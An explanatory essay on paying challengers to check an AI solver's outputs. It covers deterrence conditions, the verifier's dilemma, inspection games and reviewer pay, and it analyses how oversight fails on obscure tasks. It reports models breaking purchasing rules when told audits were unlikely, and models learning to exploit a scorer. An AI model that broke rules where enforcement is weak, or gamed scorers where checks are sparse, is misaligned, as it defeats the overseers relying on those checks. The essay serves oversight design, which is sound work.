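# Paying Challengers to Check Obscure AI Tasks When No One Expects to Find an Error

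## How paid challenges are meant to deter errors

A paid-challenge scheme oversees an AI system, called the solver, by rewarding challengers for showing that one of its outputs is wrong. A challenger is a person or another AI model that may check an output and dispute it. A judge then decides whether the disputed output is wrong. The judge is a trusted procedure, such as a panel of experts, a long battery of tests, or a structured debate. It is too expensive to use on every output, so the scheme uses it only when a challenger objects.

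These designs come partly from blockchain engineering, where people buy computation from strangers and need some assurance that the answers are right, and partly from research on training AI systems whose work people cannot easily assess. In *AI safety via market making*, an early proposal from that research, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and a second is rewarded for arguments that move the person away from that prediction. Pointing out an earlier lie is one such argument, so the hope is that lying will stop earning reward during training.

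### One round

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a protocol under which AI agents delegate work to one another. A round begins when someone publishes a task. A solver takes it on and posts a bond, a sum it will lose if the work turns out to be wrong. The solver then submits its result with supporting evidence, and a challenge window opens. During the window, anyone may examine the result, and anyone who finds an error can post their own bond and submit proof. One or more verifiers then review both sides and rule. If the challenger wins, the solver forfeits its bond and the challenger collects a bounty, which is paid only for showing an error. If the solver wins, the challenger may forfeit their bond instead. Because verifiers can also be wrong, each ruling opens a new challenge window, and the dispute ends only when a window closes without a challenge to the latest ruling.

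If nobody challenges the result, it becomes final and the solver gets its bond back. The result then counts as correct even if nobody checked it.

*TAO* (2025), a scheme for verifying the outputs of neural networks, assigns much the same roles. Both sides of a dispute stake deposits, and the loser forfeits its deposit. The arbitrating committee receives fixed pay whichever side wins, so its members earn nothing extra by favouring one. The scheme catches bad outputs through voluntary challenges and randomised audits, and it sets the reward for a successful challenge above what the challenge costs. This guarantees a profit to a challenger who already knows where the error is, but one who would have to check a hundred sound results to find a bad one needs a much larger reward.

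In AI training, the solver usually has no money to lose. Its penalty is a negative number in the training signal, which costs the developer nothing, but the developer has to pay a human challenger's bounty in real money.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system handles obscure tasks, such as assigning customs codes to rarely traded goods, and its developer pays outsiders who prove that it made an error.

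| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 50,000, in 500 categories of 100 |
| Cost of checking one output | $2 |
| Bounty for a proven error | $100 |
| True error rate (share of outputs that are wrong) | 5% |
| Believed error rate (what challengers assume) | 0.1% |
| Solver's gain from a careless answer | 1 unit of training reward |
| Gap between the reward for an accepted answer and the penalty for one proved wrong | 20 units |

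### Correcting, deterring, measuring

A check can be used to correct the error it finds, deter later ones, or measure how common errors are. People who argue about whether checking is worth paying for often have different uses in mind.

Suppose challengers check a random 5% of the month's outputs and catch every error in them. They look at 2,500 outputs and find about 125 errors. This corrects only a small share of the errors, since about 2,375 wrong answers remain, but the sample is large enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point. The deterrent effect might be worth more than either the corrections or the estimate, if the penalties make the solver careful on the 47,500 outputs that nobody checked.

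The uses also have different requirements. Correction requires the ruling to arrive before anyone relies on the output. Measurement requires random selection, because challengers who choose tasks where they expect errors produce a biased sample. Deterrence can work even if the error is discovered late, but the penalty must change what the solver does next. Shi and Joo use the phrase "ex ante deterrence" to mean discouraging an error before the solver makes it, through the prospect of a penalty.

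*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these in one experimental set-up. A solver model writes a Python program or declines to answer. A second model, the auditor, reads the program and either writes one test that it expects the program to fail or stays silent. The researchers then run the program against reference tests to find out whether it is wrong. A failing test can go back to the solver as a hint for repair, though the researchers mostly leave that aside. The outcome determines both models' rewards in training. On problems held out of training, the researchers use the same procedure to measure the share of wrong programs.

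### What deterrence means for a trained model

The idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, an offence that brings in Y is worth Y − pf, where p is the probability of conviction and f is the fine. Raising p or f therefore makes offences rarer. Becker said that the approach does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation".

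Deterrence requires even fewer assumptions with a language model, which doesn't have to know that checks exist, let alone weigh the odds of being checked. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure assigns a reward to each of the model's answers, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Careless answers therefore become rarer if they lose enough reward often enough. Agarwal and colleagues say they use incentive language "operationally" in this sense, so that an incentive toward some behaviour is a training signal that locally raises its probability.

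Because a model already in service has fixed weights, a ruling against it deters no errors until someone uses that ruling in further training. The check rate, which is the share of outputs of a given kind that challengers actually check, must therefore describe what happens during training. Announcing a check rate is a different intervention and may backfire.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how announcements about enforcement affect compliance. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that large purchases must come from certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Some models followed the rule more or less regardless of how the prompt described enforcement, while others behaved more like Becker's offender. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated the rule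 as a command and mentioned no fine. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% when the prompt described audits as likely and the fine as large. With the rule worded neutrally, mentioning weak enforcement lowered compliance in half of the models. Each figure rests on at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but a fall of 66 points is too large to be noise. The experiment did not involve training, but it suggests that telling a solver "we check one output in twenty" is a poor substitute for checking one in twenty and penalising the errors found.

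### The deterrence condition

Agarwal and colleagues give a simple model of how much checking is enough. The solver receives a reward R when its answer is accepted, either because a check found it sound or because no check took place. It receives a lower, usually negative, amount P when a check shows the answer to be wrong. A careless answer brings an additional gain G, which represents whatever ordinary training already does to favour plausible wrong answers, for instance by scoring a confident guess above an admission of ignorance. The check rate is c.

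A careful answer earns R. A careless one earns G, plus R if nobody checks it and P if somebody does:

G + (1 − c)R + cP

Subtract this from R and the advantage of care comes to c(R − P) − G. Training therefore pushes toward care when

c > G / (R − P)

In words, the check rate must exceed the solver's gain from a careless answer divided by the gap between reward and penalty. In the customs example that is 1/20, so challengers must check more than 5% of outputs. (The true error rate also happens to be 5%. The two figures have nothing to do with each other.)

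The formula understates the required check rate, partly because it treats every careless answer as a wrong one. If only half are wrong, a check on a careless answer brings a penalty half as often, and the required rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The formula also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory that grew out of Becker's essay, explain why mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. Acquitting the guilty lowers the expected fine for an offence. Convicting the innocent attaches an expected fine to good behaviour, so people gain less by behaving well. These errors multiply the gap between the two expected fines by one minus the sum of the two error rates. A judge who errs 10% of the time each way raises the required check rate from 5% to 6.25%.

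A risk-neutral offender responds only to the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it, so in theory the cheapest policy is a huge fine with very little policing. Polinsky and Shavell set out this argument, which they credit to Becker. The policy looks even better for AI, where the penalty is just a number. Widening the gap from 20 to 2,000 lowers the required check rate to 0.05%, or 25 checks a month, but leaves at least 475 of the 500 categories unexamined in any given month.

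Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this trade-off by training a small model against an automatic scorer that it could learn to exploit. They audited a random share of outputs, replacing the scorer's score with a better evaluator's and fining the model if the original score was much higher. The audit rates were 2%, 5% and 20%, with fines of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the expected fine was the same in each setting. Becker's arithmetic for risk-neutral offenders predicts equal deterrence, but frequent audits with small fines worked better. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time at the 20% audit rate, 67.2% at the 2% rate and 66.6% with no audits. The rare, large fines therefore barely improved results on this measure, though they halved the share of the score gain that was spurious.

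The likely reason is partly mechanical. Each training step used 512 outputs, so a 2% audit rate meant about ten audits per step, and the few outputs that drew the very large fine dominated the update. Larger batches would presumably reduce this effect, and the experiments used models of one to two billion parameters, with three runs per setting. Still, the deterrence condition looks more like a minimum than a target, because it compares averages, while a training run receives its penalties a few at a time.

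### The optimistic argument and its proviso

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, nobody sets the check rate in a paid-challenge scheme. It depends on how many challengers think checking is worthwhile, and the argument for such schemes is that the market will supply enough of them.

Shi and Joo consider a wrong result that at least one participant can prove wrong at some finite cost F. Whoever does so collects the solver's bond B. A challenger who puts the probability of an error at P_e can expect to make P_e × B − F by investigating, which is positive whenever B is larger than F/P_e. They argue that somebody will therefore take the chance to profit from any provable error, so the solver has no reason to cheat. They conclude that with bonds of the right size, truthful work is the equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by departing from it alone.

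P_e stands for two different quantities. In the solver's calculation, it is the chance that a wrong result will draw a challenge. In the challenger's, it is the challenger's own estimate of the chance that the result is wrong. These need not match each other or the true error rate. A challenger could profit from finding an error that nobody suspects, but has little reason to look for it. Shi and Joo's whole argument therefore depends on their proviso that the error must be verifiable and P_e "non-negligible".

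The customs example does not meet the proviso. At the true error rate of 5%, a $2 check earns an average bounty of $5, a profit of $3, so challengers should want to check. But they believe the error rate is 0.1%, so they expect a check to earn only ten cents. To break even, they would have to believe the rate was 2%, twenty times as high. So nobody checks, although the check rate needs to be above 5%, and every careless answer still yields its full gain.

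Shi and Joo concede this for what they call low-visibility or low-salience tasks, which are too obscure or routine for many challengers to think of checking. They propose subsidising challengers to investigate "regardless of expected profit". They maintain that only deterrence is at risk, because any falsifiable error is guaranteed to be corrected eventually. That seems to overstate what their protocol guarantees. An unchallenged result becomes final when the challenge window closes, so an error that no one looks for in time is never corrected.

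Better-informed challengers would help, but perhaps not for long. If their checks work, errors disappear, and challengers lose the income that paid for their checking. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

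## Why accurate work leaves challengers with nothing to earn

Suppose the challengers in the customs example find out that the true error rate is 5%. Checking now looks profitable, so they start. Once they check more than 5% of outputs, training favours careful answers and the error rate begins to fall. The profit on each check falls too, and is gone by the time the error rate reaches 2%. The challengers then stop checking, even though they have judged the odds correctly, and training favours careless answers again.

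### The verifier's dilemma

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) describe the verifier's dilemma in *It Takes Two* and credit the name to 2015 blockchain work by Luu and colleagues. If a scheme deters cheating, no rational solver cheats. If no solver cheats and checking takes effort, a challenger does best by approving everything without checking. If every challenger does that, the scheme no longer deters cheating.

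They also prove, more generally, that no payment scheme can sustain an equilibrium in which the solver always works honestly and challengers always check honestly, if challengers can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes an honest check, and checking costs something. If the solver and all the other challengers are honest, a challenger who checks will always report "success". One who reports "success" without checking collects the same payment and saves the cost of the check.

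This argument holds for any size of payment, and for payments other than bounties. A developer who pays $3 for every report of "no error found" will get plenty of them, whether or not anyone has checked the work. The argument assumes that honest work always passes, which is why some schemes plant known errors for challengers to find.

The theorem shows that constant checking and no cheating can't coexist, but it doesn't determine how much cheating remains. That amount depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

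### One solver and one challenger

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, work this out for a rollup, a service that processes transactions away from a blockchain and posts the results to it. In an "optimistic" rollup, a posted result stands unless somebody challenges it in time. Their game has one solver, who posts a true or a false claim, and one challenger, who either checks the claim or doesn't. Four amounts matter. (R stood for a training reward in the deterrence condition, but here it is a deposit.)

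| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a rollup |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of checking one claim | $1 |
| R | Deposit that passes from solver to challenger when the challenger catches a false claim | $1 million |
| L | Challenger's loss when a false claim goes through | $100,000 |
| U | Solver's gain when a false claim goes through | $1 billion |

The payoffs are as follows, with the challenger's first and the solver's second.

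| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger checks | R − C, −R | −C, 0 |
| Challenger doesn't check | −L, U | 0, 0 |

As long as a check costs less than R + L, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the challenger always checks, the solver does best to tell the truth, but then the challenger can save the dollar by not checking. Without checks, the solver does best to steal the billion, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the solver cheats and the challenger checks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

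Let π be the chance that the claim is false. A challenger who checks earns πR − C on average, and one who doesn't earns −πL. These are equal when

πR − C = −πL, so π = C / (R + L)

Let α be the chance that the challenger checks. A true claim earns the solver nothing. A false one costs the solver R if the challenger checks and brings in U otherwise. The solver is indifferent when

(1 − α)U − αR = 0, so α = U / (R + U)

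The scheme fails when a claim is false and the challenger doesn't check it. The probability of this is

π(1 − α) = CR / ((R + L)(R + U))

With the rollup's values, about one claim in 1.1 million is false and the challenger checks 99.9% of claims, so a false claim gets through about once in 1.1 billion claims. A billion dollars is stolen each time, so theft averages about 91 cents per claim, slightly less than the cost of a check.

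So the dilemma matters little in a rollup of this kind, because the deposit is a million times the cost of a check. The customs example is much less favourable because the bounty is only fifty times the cost of a check, and the challengers are outsiders who lose nothing when they miss an error, so L is zero. They are indifferent to checking when 2/100, or 2%, of outputs are wrong. By the deterrence condition, the solver is indifferent when challengers check 5% of outputs. If both sides settle at these rates, 1.9% of outputs are both wrong and unchecked, which is 950 a month. To reduce the error rate to 0.1%, the developer would have to offer a bounty of $2,000.

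This calculation assumes that the solver could avoid every error by taking more care. A real model also makes mistakes that no penalty would prevent. If those mistakes alone affect more than 2% of outputs, challengers will always have income, although their checks will no longer do much to deter errors. The dilemma is most serious when a solver can do very accurate work but does it only under threat of a penalty.

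### Heavier penalties, fewer checks

Under the formula for α, a larger deposit lowers the check rate, even though the challenger collects the deposit. Mamageishvili and Felten explain that a larger deposit would make checking more attractive if the rate of false claims stayed the same, but it also makes false claims rarer, which leaves the challenger with less to find.

Raising the deposit from $1 million to $100 million makes false claims about 91 times rarer, but it also raises the share of claims that the challenger doesn't check by a factor of 91, from 0.1% to 9.1%. The chance that a false claim gets through is therefore exactly the same at both deposits. It is slightly higher at deposits between them, peaking at √(UL), or $10 million.

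The political scientist George Tsebelis made a similar argument about crime in 1989. Becker had treated the probability of conviction as fixed, but Tsebelis pointed out that the police also respond to incentives and will inspect less if there is less crime to find. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set out a simple version. An offender gains g from an offence and loses p if an inspector looks. The inspector spends k on each inspection and earns r if it uncovers an offence. In equilibrium, people offend at the rate k/r and inspectors inspect at the rate g/p, so raising the punishment p reduces inspection but has no effect on crime.

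AI training resembles Tsebelis's game more than the rollup, because the developer can change the solver's penalty without changing the challenger's bounty. In the customs example, widening the gap between reward and penalty from 20 units to 2,000 would cut the equilibrium check rate from 5% to 0.05%. The error rate would stay at 2%, because it depends only on the cost of a check and the bounty. A larger penalty, even if it is free to impose, is therefore much less useful if challengers choose how often to check than if the check rate is fixed.

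Heavier penalties can even backfire if nobody can see how hard the inspectors are working. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, considers an authority that observes only how many offenders its agent catches. A low count could mean that the agent is lazy, or so diligent that few people offend. When different amounts of monitoring would produce the same count, the authority can get only the smallest of them. Raising the expected punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it reduces the maximum monitoring the authority can sustain. A developer who judges challengers by the number of errors they report faces much the same problem.

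### More challengers, less checking by each

Mamageishvili and Felten also consider recruiting more challengers. In this version of their game, challengers decide independently whether to check, and they split the deposit if more than one catches the same false claim. The solver cares only whether at least one challenger checks. In equilibrium, the chance of this is still U/(R + U), or 99.9%, however many challengers there are, because each one checks less often as more are added.

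| Number of challengers | Chance that each one checks | False claims per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 74.8% | 3.7 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 5.3 |

False claims become more common because a challenger now expects to share the reward, and also expects that somebody else will probably catch the error anyway. Checking is worth the dollar only if there are more false claims to catch. About one false claim in a thousand gets through in every row, so failures rise from 0.9 per billion claims with one challenger to about five per billion with twelve. (The paper prints a failure rate of about 3.4 per million for twelve challengers, but it seems to have multiplied by the chance that somebody checks, where the formula calls for the chance that nobody does.)

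The extra checking is also wasteful. Twelve challengers together do about five checks per claim, compared with one for a single challenger, but are no more likely to catch a false claim. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend having as few challengers as possible, though more than one may be necessary because some will be offline.

Outsiders who haven't put up a stake may not check at all. Mamageishvili and Felten consider one challenger who has put up a stake and one who hasn't. The staked challenger's checks keep the false-claim rate down to C/(R + L). At that rate, a challenger who won both the solver's deposit and the other challenger's stake on every false claim would only break even. The outsider wins only when the staked challenger has failed to check, which is rare, so the outsider would lose money by checking and never does.

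A thousand registered challengers may provide no more protection than one, and a developer learns very little about the check rate by counting them.

### How people behave in inspection games

These equilibria require everyone to work out what everyone else will do. Several laboratory experiments have tested whether people really behave this way.

Rauhut and Junker recruited 196 people at the University of Leipzig, who first earned money in a quiz. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be a potential thief or an inspector for 30 rounds, and formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors every round. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one potential thief and could pay 5 points to inspect, receiving 10 for uncovering a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25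 in the other half. Some groups had the light punishment first and others the heavy one, so that the order would not distort the comparison.

In theory, the heavier punishment should have cut the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and left the theft rate at 50%. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft fell by more than inspection did. Under light punishment, there was less inspection and more theft than the theory predicts, and under heavy punishment the reverse was true. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), which appears to describe the same participants, Rauhut adds that people learn only slowly in these games.

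A later experiment varied the inspectors' reward. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, divided 200 people into citizens who could steal and inspectors who could catch them. Game theory predicts that a larger reward for catching thieves will reduce theft without increasing inspection, because citizens expect inspectors to be more motivated and so steal less. Theft did fall, but inspectors also inspected more.

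*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for keeping it. The standard analysis of the game favours fines and predicts that bonuses will backfire, presumably because an inspector who must pay a bonus whenever they find good behaviour has less reason to inspect. In the experiment, fines did deter rule-breaking. The prediction about bonuses matters less for AI training, where a bonus for a solver whose answer passes a check is only a number and takes nothing from the challenger.

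Overall, people respond to their own incentives more than they would in equilibrium, so larger bounties probably lead to some extra checking and heavier penalties probably reduce errors. But inspectors also checked less when punishment rose, as Tsebelis predicted.

A more serious limitation is that theft was common in Rauhut and Junker's experiment. At the predicted rate of 50%, half of inspections would have found a theft. A challenger reviewing an accurate AI system might check several hundred correct answers in a row. These experiments don't show how long people would keep paying to inspect when errors are that rare.

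People may also check for reasons that the payoffs leave out. Landis (2023) models the same dilemma in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* and observes that people do check rollups even when they can expect no reward. Frequent users want to be sure of their own transactions, and running the checking software gives traders access to useful data. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model implies, because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputations. In the customs example, an importer who has overpaid duty has a good reason to look for the error. These motives help least with obscure tasks, because fewer people have a personal interest in the answers.

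Landis explained in 2023 that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because existing rollups had not let outsiders post results. The apparent safety of those rollups therefore does not show that the dilemma is harmless.

### Paying reviewers for accuracy

A developer who replaces bounties with hired reviewers, paid according to how accurate the reviewed work turns out to be, faces a similar difficulty. As an AI system becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate people to oversee it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, lists three ways a firm might rationally respond: delay adopting the better system, rely on AI alone and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers alert.

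Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. In their model, an AI assistant gets a task wrong with probability p. A reviewer then decides how much effort to spend, and catches an error with probability q, which rises with effort. The employer cannot observe the effort. The final answer is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q)

If the error rate p is 0.1%, a reviewer who does nothing submits work that is 99.9% accurate, and a perfect reviewer submits work that is 100% accurate. The reviewer's effort can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so pay has to rise very steeply over that range.

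The first theorem assumes that pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and that reviewers are indifferent to risk. Sustaining a given level of effort then requires an expected payment of at least K/p per task, where p is the AI's error rate and K is a constant that depends on the effort required. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the minimum. Suppose the customs developer pays a reviewer for every correct final answer, and each check costs the reviewer $2. Checking raises the chance of a correct answer by p, so the payment must be at least $40 when the error rate is 5% and $2,000 when it is 0.1%. The reviewer collects this payment on nearly every task, because nearly every answer is right.

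A bounty is cheaper in this respect. At an error rate of 0.1% it also has to be $2,000, but the developer pays it only for the one output in a thousand where the reviewer catches an error, so the average cost is $2 per check. Neither theorem in Yin and colleagues' paper covers such a bounty, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong to begin with, as well as on whether the final answer is right. Any fixed bounty also stops being worthwhile for the reviewer once errors are rare enough.

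The second theorem covers any bonus under which more correct answers never reduce pay, not just one that rises in a straight line with accuracy. For example, the employer could pay very little up to 99% accuracy and a great deal above it. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must still be at least K log(1/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. This minimum grows faster for reviewers who value each extra dollar less than the one before.

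The proof starts from the slope of the pay schedule. When accuracy is x, the remaining error rate is at most 1 − x, and pay must rise at a rate of at least K/(1 − x) to make effort worthwhile. Integrating that slope from zero to x gives K log(1/(1 − x)). This requirement grows much more slowly than K/p as the error rate p falls. When p drops from 5% to 0.1%, K/p grows fifty-fold, while K log(1/p) only a little more than doubles.

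### Why spot checks do not solve it

The theorems apply even if the employer picks some of the reviewer's answers at random and checks them thoroughly. The employer still pays according to whether ordinary answers are correct, and the random draw only decides which answers count.

A spot check tests the answer, which was probably right before the reviewer saw it. If the AI's error rate is 0.1% and the employer inspects 100 answers from a reviewer who has read none of them, there is a 90% chance that all 100 are correct. A diligent reviewer would also score 100, and a larger prize for passing wouldn't help the employer tell the two reviewers apart.

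Questions the employer already knows the answer to have the same weakness if the AI suggests the right answer to nearly all of them. Comparing reviewers with each other has it too, since two people who both accept the AI's suggestions without reading them will agree perfectly. To fix this, Yin and colleagues include some tasks with deliberately wrong AI suggestions, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on p.

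The impossibility result covers only payment rules that must work at every value of p. An employer who knows p can design a rule for that value. If p is 0.1%, for example, the employer could group answers into batches of 1,000 and pay a bonus only if every answer in the batch is correct. A reviewer who does nothing has a 37% chance of the bonus, and one who checks everything is certain to get it. Checking the batch costs $2,000, so a risk-neutral reviewer will do it for a bonus of about $3,200. That is $3.20 per answer, compared with $2,000 under the straight-line rule.

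This isn't very practical, because the judge has to examine a thousand answers before the employer can pay a single bonus, and the reviewer loses the whole bonus by missing one error. It also depends heavily on an accurate value of p. If the true error rate is 0.01%, a reviewer who checks nothing has a 90% chance of the bonus, and checking the batch adds only about $300 to the reviewer's expected pay. Both the employer and the reviewer would need a good estimate of how often the AI fails at this kind of task, and they are unlikely to have one for obscure tasks.

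## Why challengers misjudge obscure tasks

Challengers in the verifier's dilemma stop checking because it is no longer profitable, whereas those in the customs example never start because they underestimate the error rate. They believe the rate is 0.1%, at which a check would lose an average of $1.90. At the true rate of 5%, a check earns an average of $3, so by not checking the 50,000 outputs each month, they miss out on about $150,000 a month.

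Whether challengers notice a mistake this expensive depends on how they could find out they are wrong and how much finding out would cost them.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Challengers would raise their estimate of the error rate if they saw more errors. But they see errors only by checking, and their low estimate is why they don't check. Months then pass without a proven error, as they expected. Game theorists call such a belief self-confirming. It is false, but the people who hold it never do anything that would produce evidence against it. Their estimate may even fall over time. A newcomer who learns that the system has assigned 600,000 customs codes in a year without one proven error may well decide that 0.1% was too high.

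To the developer, this looks the same as a solver so accurate that checking it would be a waste of money, because challengers earn no bounties in either case. In the equilibrium of the verifier's dilemma, by contrast, challengers would check about 2,500 outputs a month, find about 50 errors, break even, and be right about the error rate.

To find out whether a belief about the error rate is mistaken, someone has to check outputs without waiting for a reason to expect errors. A random sample of 100 outputs costs $200 to check. All 100 have a 90% chance of being correct if the error rate is 0.1%, but a 0.6% chance if it is 5%. Distinguishing 5% from the break-even rate of 2% takes a larger sample. In 500 outputs, a checker would expect about 25 errors at 5% and 10 at 2%.

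The sample also has to come from the kind of task being checked. An average error rate of 5% could mean that every category has a few errors, or that 25 of the 500 categories are entirely wrong and the rest are perfect. Complaints from importers are a poor substitute for sampling, because importers mostly complain about codes that have cost them money.

### The belief gap

In *How to verify computation with a rational network*, Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) design a way to buy computation from strangers. Their protocol picks a small group of challengers at random and gives each a modest payment for taking part. They make the prize for proving an error much larger, because a challenger who thinks an error is unlikely might otherwise not do the work.

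Their example is a multiplication of two matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Challengers sample entries of the answer. The payment covers the work it would take to find a mistake if 10% of the entries were wrong, which is about ten entries on average. The prize is 50 times the payment. If a challenger believes that the chance of finding a mistake is only 1 in 5,000, the prize adds just 50/5,000, or one hundredth, of the payment to what they expect to earn. They would need to put the chance at 1 in 50 before the prize alone justified the work. (The customs bounty is also 50 times the cost of a check, so the break-even belief is the same 2%.)

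Jain and colleagues think challengers can't work out by reasoning whether to accept a job, because they can't know in advance how likely an anonymous solver is to make a mistake.

The challenger can also be wrong about how widely the errors are spread. If one entry is wrong in an answer with a million entries, a random sample of ten has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. A challenger who samples honestly will almost certainly find nothing and miss the reward. Jain and colleagues therefore prefer to pay challengers to redo the whole computation. That removes the uncertainty about where to look, but they acknowledge that challengers can still misjudge how likely an error is.

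An earlier theorem in the same paper doesn't address this gap. It requires a deposit of at least four times the cost of solving or challenging, and a successful challenger receives half of the loser's deposit. At the smallest deposit allowed, that is twice what the challenger spent, so a challenger who doesn't already know that the answer is wrong would need to see at least a 50% chance of an error to expect to break even.

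### What it costs to find out

A challenger who doubts the 0.1% error rate could try a few checks. Suppose they think that one category in fifty is bad, with 5% of its outputs wrong, and that the other 49 are perfect. The average error rate is then still 0.1%, so a single check still loses $1.90 on average. But each category has 1,200 outputs a year, and a challenger who found a bad one could spend a year making checks that earn an average of $3 each.

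Ten trial checks in one category cost $20. If the category is bad, they turn up at least one error 40% of the time, and 1,190 outputs are left to check. The expected profit from the trial is therefore

(1/50 × $50) + (1/50 × 40% × 1,190 × $3) − $20 ≈ $10

where the first $50 is the average bounty income from ten checks in a bad category. So a patient challenger should explore a little even while believing that errors are very rare. A low estimate is not enough by itself to keep everybody away.

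Ten dollars is a thin margin, though, and the cost of learning an unfamiliar kind of task can easily exceed it. Somebody who has never classified antique musical instruments has to study the rules before they can recognise a wrong code. If that costs $100, no number of trial checks is worthwhile unless the challenger thinks at least one category in eighteen is bad. In a category with 10,000 outputs a month instead of 100, the same study followed by forty trial checks would be worth about $6,000, because the challenger could use what they learned on more outputs. Obscurity probably matters mainly because a rare kind of task offers few bounties to offset the cost of learning it.

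The calculation also assumes that the explorer has the category to themselves for a year. Once the explorer proves an error, other challengers know where to look. If one rival takes half of the remaining income, the ten-check trial loses about $5 on average. Exploration is still worth as much to challengers as a group, and more to the developer, who learns about a faulty category. But the explorer pays for all of it, so each challenger does better to wait for someone else to explore. The explorer also loses the income that was supposed to repay the search if the first ruling leads the developer to fix the category through retraining.

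Challengers may also waste effort repeating each other's unsuccessful searches. A challenger who checks forty outputs and finds no errors has learned something useful but has no reason to publish it, so the next challenger may repeat the same forty checks.

An explorer also can't be sure of collecting the bounty on the first error. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, study schemes in which several people can challenge a false claim but only one can win. On many blockchains, whoever pays most gets their transaction processed first, so challengers who have already found the error will bid away almost all of the prize, and the winner can't recover what they spent looking. If the solver controls the auction, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because the money goes back to the solver.

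A random draw among the challengers is fairer, but the reward must at least cover what they all spend on checking, plus the cost of pursuing the dispute. Ten people who each spend $2 checking the same customs code would need a bounty of at least $20 if they knew it was wrong, and at least $400 if they put the chance of an error at 5%. Lee and colleagues' model covers only the easier case, in which fraud has taken place and everyone knows the possible payoffs.

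### Silence as evidence

The more outputs challengers have checked in a category, the more reason a developer has to take a lack of proven errors as a sign that the solver does well there. Suppose a category has 100 outputs, each with a 5% chance of error. If challengers check 50 of them, there is only an 8% chance that they find no errors, so finding none is good evidence of quality. If they check one, the chance is 95%. If they check none, they are certain to find no errors, and the developer learns nothing about quality.

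In most fields nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed, but the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen let researchers estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons not to miss another fraud. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also examined these companies more closely.

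Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred misconduct that was already under way. If both groups were equally prone to fraud, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then

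share detected in normal times = (rate exposed at other companies) / (rate exposed at former Andersen clients)

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It comes from the two kinds of misconduct a new auditor was most likely to find, namely frauds that auditors exposed and corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors. Broader measures, covering securities lawsuits and regulators' enforcement actions, gave 47% and 52%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the share at one quarter.

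The assumption that the two groups were equally prone to fraud holds up fairly well. By eight different measures, Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to have misbehaved between 1998 and 2000. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference. Suspicion had fallen on these companies because of their auditor, which had little to do with their own conduct, so the episode came reasonably close to a random check. The other assumption is surely too strong. Some fraud must have stayed hidden even from the new auditors, so the true detection rate is probably lower than the estimate. ("Fraud" here includes allegations that companies settled out of court.)

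Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If a third of these frauds come to light, a company with a clean record still has about a 7% chance of being an offender, so a clean record is only weak evidence of honesty.

The study doesn't show that anyone had underestimated fraud before 2001. Auditors and journalists may have known roughly how much there was and chosen not to look for it. Andersen's collapse raised both suspicion and the rewards for looking, so the study can't distinguish a mistaken belief about fraud from a correct judgment that checking wasn't worth the trouble.

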